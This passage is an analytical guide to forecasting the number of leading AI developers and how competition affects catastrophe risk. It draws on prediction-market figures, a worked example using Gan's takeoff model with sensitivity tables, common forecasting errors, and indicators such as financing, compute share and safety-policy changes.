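| How many new labs will be leading within two years of their founding, before 2030? | Metaculus, June 2026 | 0 or 1: 49.8%; 2 or 3: 32.9%; 4 or 5: 11.9% |
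| Will any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI arm, xAI and Meta's AI arm merge by the end of 2027? | Manifold, December 2025 | 9% |
| Which company will have the best model at the end of December 2026? | Polymarket, July 2026 | Google 12%, OpenAI 9%, xAI 3% |
| Which companies will have a top-ranked model at some point in 2026? | Solflare, June 2026 | OpenAI 51%, Meta 28%, xAI 23% |
| Will the US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030? | Metaculus, June 2026 | 5% |

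OpenAI has 9 per cent in one row and 51 per cent in another mainly because the questions differ. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the ranking at a single moment, while the market in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* pays out if a company reaches first place at any time before 2027. Both use a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, so neither measures the strongest model a company has built. The Polymarket prices also deserve little weight because traders had staked only $194 on OpenAI's contract and $1,400 on Google's when Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* recorded them.

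Forecasts of how many new leading labs will emerge also change over time. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), forecasters favoured "0 or 1". "2 or 3" had overtaken it by November 2025, but "0 or 1" was ahead again by June 2026.

FutureSearch forecasts each newcomer separately. Its median date for a frontier model is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. Three more research-led firms have medians between 2036 and 2039. These dates are very uncertain, with Safe Superintelligence's range running from November 2027 to July 2039.

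The early ends of these ranges still matter to a forecast for 2028. The first three firms each have roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2028. If each has a 12 per cent chance by the end of that year, and their arrivals are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 32 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because all three depend on some of the same things, such as whether today's methods stop improving.

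### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a forecaster predicts how many leading developers there will be at the end of 2028. A developer counts as leading if its best model is within five points of the top score on Epoch AI's index. The forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance to two leading developers, 40 per cent to three and 30 per cent to four or more. A large technology company then announces that it will stop paying for frontier models, and the forecaster changes the probabilities to 50, 35 and 15 per cent.

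The risks come from Gan's takeoff model, in which a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent. The forecaster assumes that a common rule is more likely with fewer developers.

| Leading developers | Probability before the news | After the news | Risk if they race | Chance of a common rule | Risk allowing for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 53% | 40% | 34.2% |
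| 3 | 40% | 35% | 75% | 20% | 61.2% |
| 4 or more | 30% | 15% | 81% | 10% | 73.5% |

If the developers always race, the total risk is 0.3 × 53 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.3 × 81, or 70 per cent, before the news about the number of developers and 65 per cent after it. If the forecast allows for a common rule, the total is 57 per cent before the news and 50 per cent after it. Allowing for a common rule therefore lowers the risk by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 for the news.

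It helps to vary those assumptions before trusting the result.

| Chance of a common rule with 2, 3, and 4 or more developers | Risk before the news | After the news | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 40%, 20%, 10% | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| 23% in every case | 55% | 51% | 4 |
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 54% | 53% | 1 |
| 5% in every case | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, but the rule can delay arrival by 12 months at most | 66% | 61% | 5 |

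In the fourth row, a common rule is more likely when there are more developers, perhaps because a crowded race persuades governments to step in. Losing a developer then hardly reduces the total risk, and would increase it if the chance of a common rule with four or more developers were slightly above 50 per cent instead of 40. So two forecasters who agree about the number of developers can still disagree about whether a fall in that number would reduce the risk.

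The last row replaces the 6 per cent with 47 per cent, the figure Gan's model gives if a common rule can delay arrival by only 12 months. The assumptions about cooperation then affect the forecast slightly less than the change in the number of developers does.

A 40 per cent chance of a common rule is also high compared with forecasts on the forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether the labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. In November 2025 forecasters put the chance at 0.5 per cent, and the labs made no such commitment. An American–Chinese treaty, which forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance, is closer to what Gan's rule would need, but they made that forecast before the two governments announced their dialogue in September 2026.

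### Adjusting the example

The table treats all developers as equal private firms, which they aren't. Suppose two of four developers are in the United States and two are in China, and each government holds its own firms to a domestic rule. The earlier calculation for this arrangement implies a risk below 49 per cent in Gan's model, compared with 81 per cent for four separate firms. But if the governments value winning ten times as much as firms do, and each month of head start counts for twice as much, the risk returns to 81 per cent.

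Even without governments, the value of winning can matter as much as the number of developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, with three developers, cutting the commercial prize from half to a quarter of the industry's total value lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, if nothing else changes.

A forecaster can account for monitoring by adjusting the chance of a common rule. Leads are harder to include because Gan's model leaves out rivals' observable leads. A forecaster who expects one developer to be a year ahead can use the race models with unequal teams to judge the direction of the lead's effect, but shouldn't adjust Gan's percentages by an exact amount.

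It also helps to check whether a forecast is physically possible. When Epoch AI projected the number of large models, it added up the electricity that all the training runs would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered the assumed investment in both. It also compared its assumptions with separate forecasts from 13 staff members.

### Where forecasts go wrong

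The easiest mistake is to assume that a change in the number of developers causes whatever happens alongside it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious accident. If one happens, there is an 80 per cent chance that new rules drive some developers out, and an 80 per cent chance that the rest start testing for longer. If there is no accident, the chance of each outcome is 20 per cent. The number of developers has no effect on testing in this example, yet longer testing occurs in 58 per cent of the futures where the number falls and only 26 per cent of those where it doesn't.

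Rising costs can mislead forecasters in the same way if they push out weaker firms and also make the survivors hurry to earn their money back. Conditional questions on forecasting platforms don't solve the problem. One pair on Metaculus asked when AGI would arrive if three labs did or didn't agree to constrain capabilities before 2026. The forecasts were May 2030 with an agreement and April 2028 without one. An agreement could cause that two-year difference, but labs might also be more likely to agree if AGI was further away and they had less to lose by holding back. No agreement came, so Metaculus annulled the first question, and the accuracy of that forecast can't be checked.

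Another mistake is to project costs without also projecting revenue and estimating how much parent companies will contribute. Considered alone, tmychow's higher estimate for a data centre in 2028 makes consolidation look almost unavoidable, because the data centre would take all of Microsoft's cash and four years of its free cash flow. But the industry's spending has repeatedly surprised people who thought it was near a limit. In December 2024, Sequoia Capital predicted that capital spending would begin to stabilise in 2025. A year later, Sequoia's *AI in 2026* described the large technology companies' demand as "stronger than ever".

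Counting firms without considering the gaps between them can change a forecast substantially. Second Thoughts counted five companies that could afford a cutting-edge model in 2026, but described only two as setting the pace. Entering five into Gan's model gives a risk of 81 per cent, while entering two gives 53 per cent. It is safer to report the results for both counts.

Finally, every model has limits outside which its numbers mean nothing. The 53, 75 and 81 per cent all depend on three developers choosing to put half their compute into capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that no level of competition makes that an equilibrium if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals choose half would do better either by almost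 stopping or by going as fast as possible. Someone who agrees with the typical AI researcher, whose estimate is 5 to 10 per cent, may therefore be unable to use these figures at all. (Those surveys don't ask about a race at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous.)

### What to watch

A forecaster can decide in advance how much a piece of news should count. In the worked example, the chance of ending with two leading developers was 30 per cent before the announcement. If a parent company is three times as likely to stop paying when the outcome is two leaders as when it is any other number, the odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, and the probability rises to 56 per cent. The forecaster's move to 50 per cent was therefore slightly cautious.

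| Indicator | Where to follow it | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Epoch AI's database of revenue, funding and staff | A parent company cuts its budget, or a newcomer raises enough to match a leader's yearly compute bill |
| Share of compute | Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips | A new developer reaches half of the leader's compute, or an existing one falls below it |
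| Lag | Capability indices and government evaluations | A follower gains on the frontier for several releases in a row |
| Testing time | Release dates, and outside evaluators' accounts of when they got access | Testing gets shorter soon after a rival's release |
| Policies that depend on rivals | New versions of developers' safety frameworks | A developer relaxes a safeguard and names a competitor as the reason |

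Financing can change quickly for smaller firms. FutureSearch reports that Reflection AI rents its compute for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A $5 billion investment from Nvidia gave Safe Superintelligence early access to new chips, which the companies say will increase its compute tenfold.

To judge whether the lag is growing, it helps to compare a follower's rate of improvement with the frontier's, which has been 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. A follower that improves more slowly is falling behind, even if each release sets a record for the company. One good release is weak evidence that a follower is catching up, because the margins of error are often several points wide.

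Testing time is the indicator closest to the behaviour in dispute, but it is also the hardest to measure. Developers seldom announce when a model finished training, so outsiders can't tell whether testing took a long time or just started late. Job advertisements can serve as a rough substitute for part of this measure. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements daily, and a forecaster could use the archive to work out whether the share of safety jobs is growing or shrinking.

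The safety policies provide the clearest signal. If OpenAI announces that it has relaxed its requirements because of a rival's release, that will be better evidence that competitors make developers less careful than any change in the number of developers. If several rivals release weakly protected systems and OpenAI still keeps its requirements, a forecaster should reduce the model's estimate of an extra competitor's effect.

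Some events would make the whole calculation obsolete. Second Thoughts lists AI research that runs without people, robots that automate physical work and could shift the advantage to China, and shocks such as an American ban on data centres or a conflict that stops chip production in Taiwan. After any of these, the forecaster would have to start again from the definition of a leading developer, because the leading firms might no longer be competing over the same thing.
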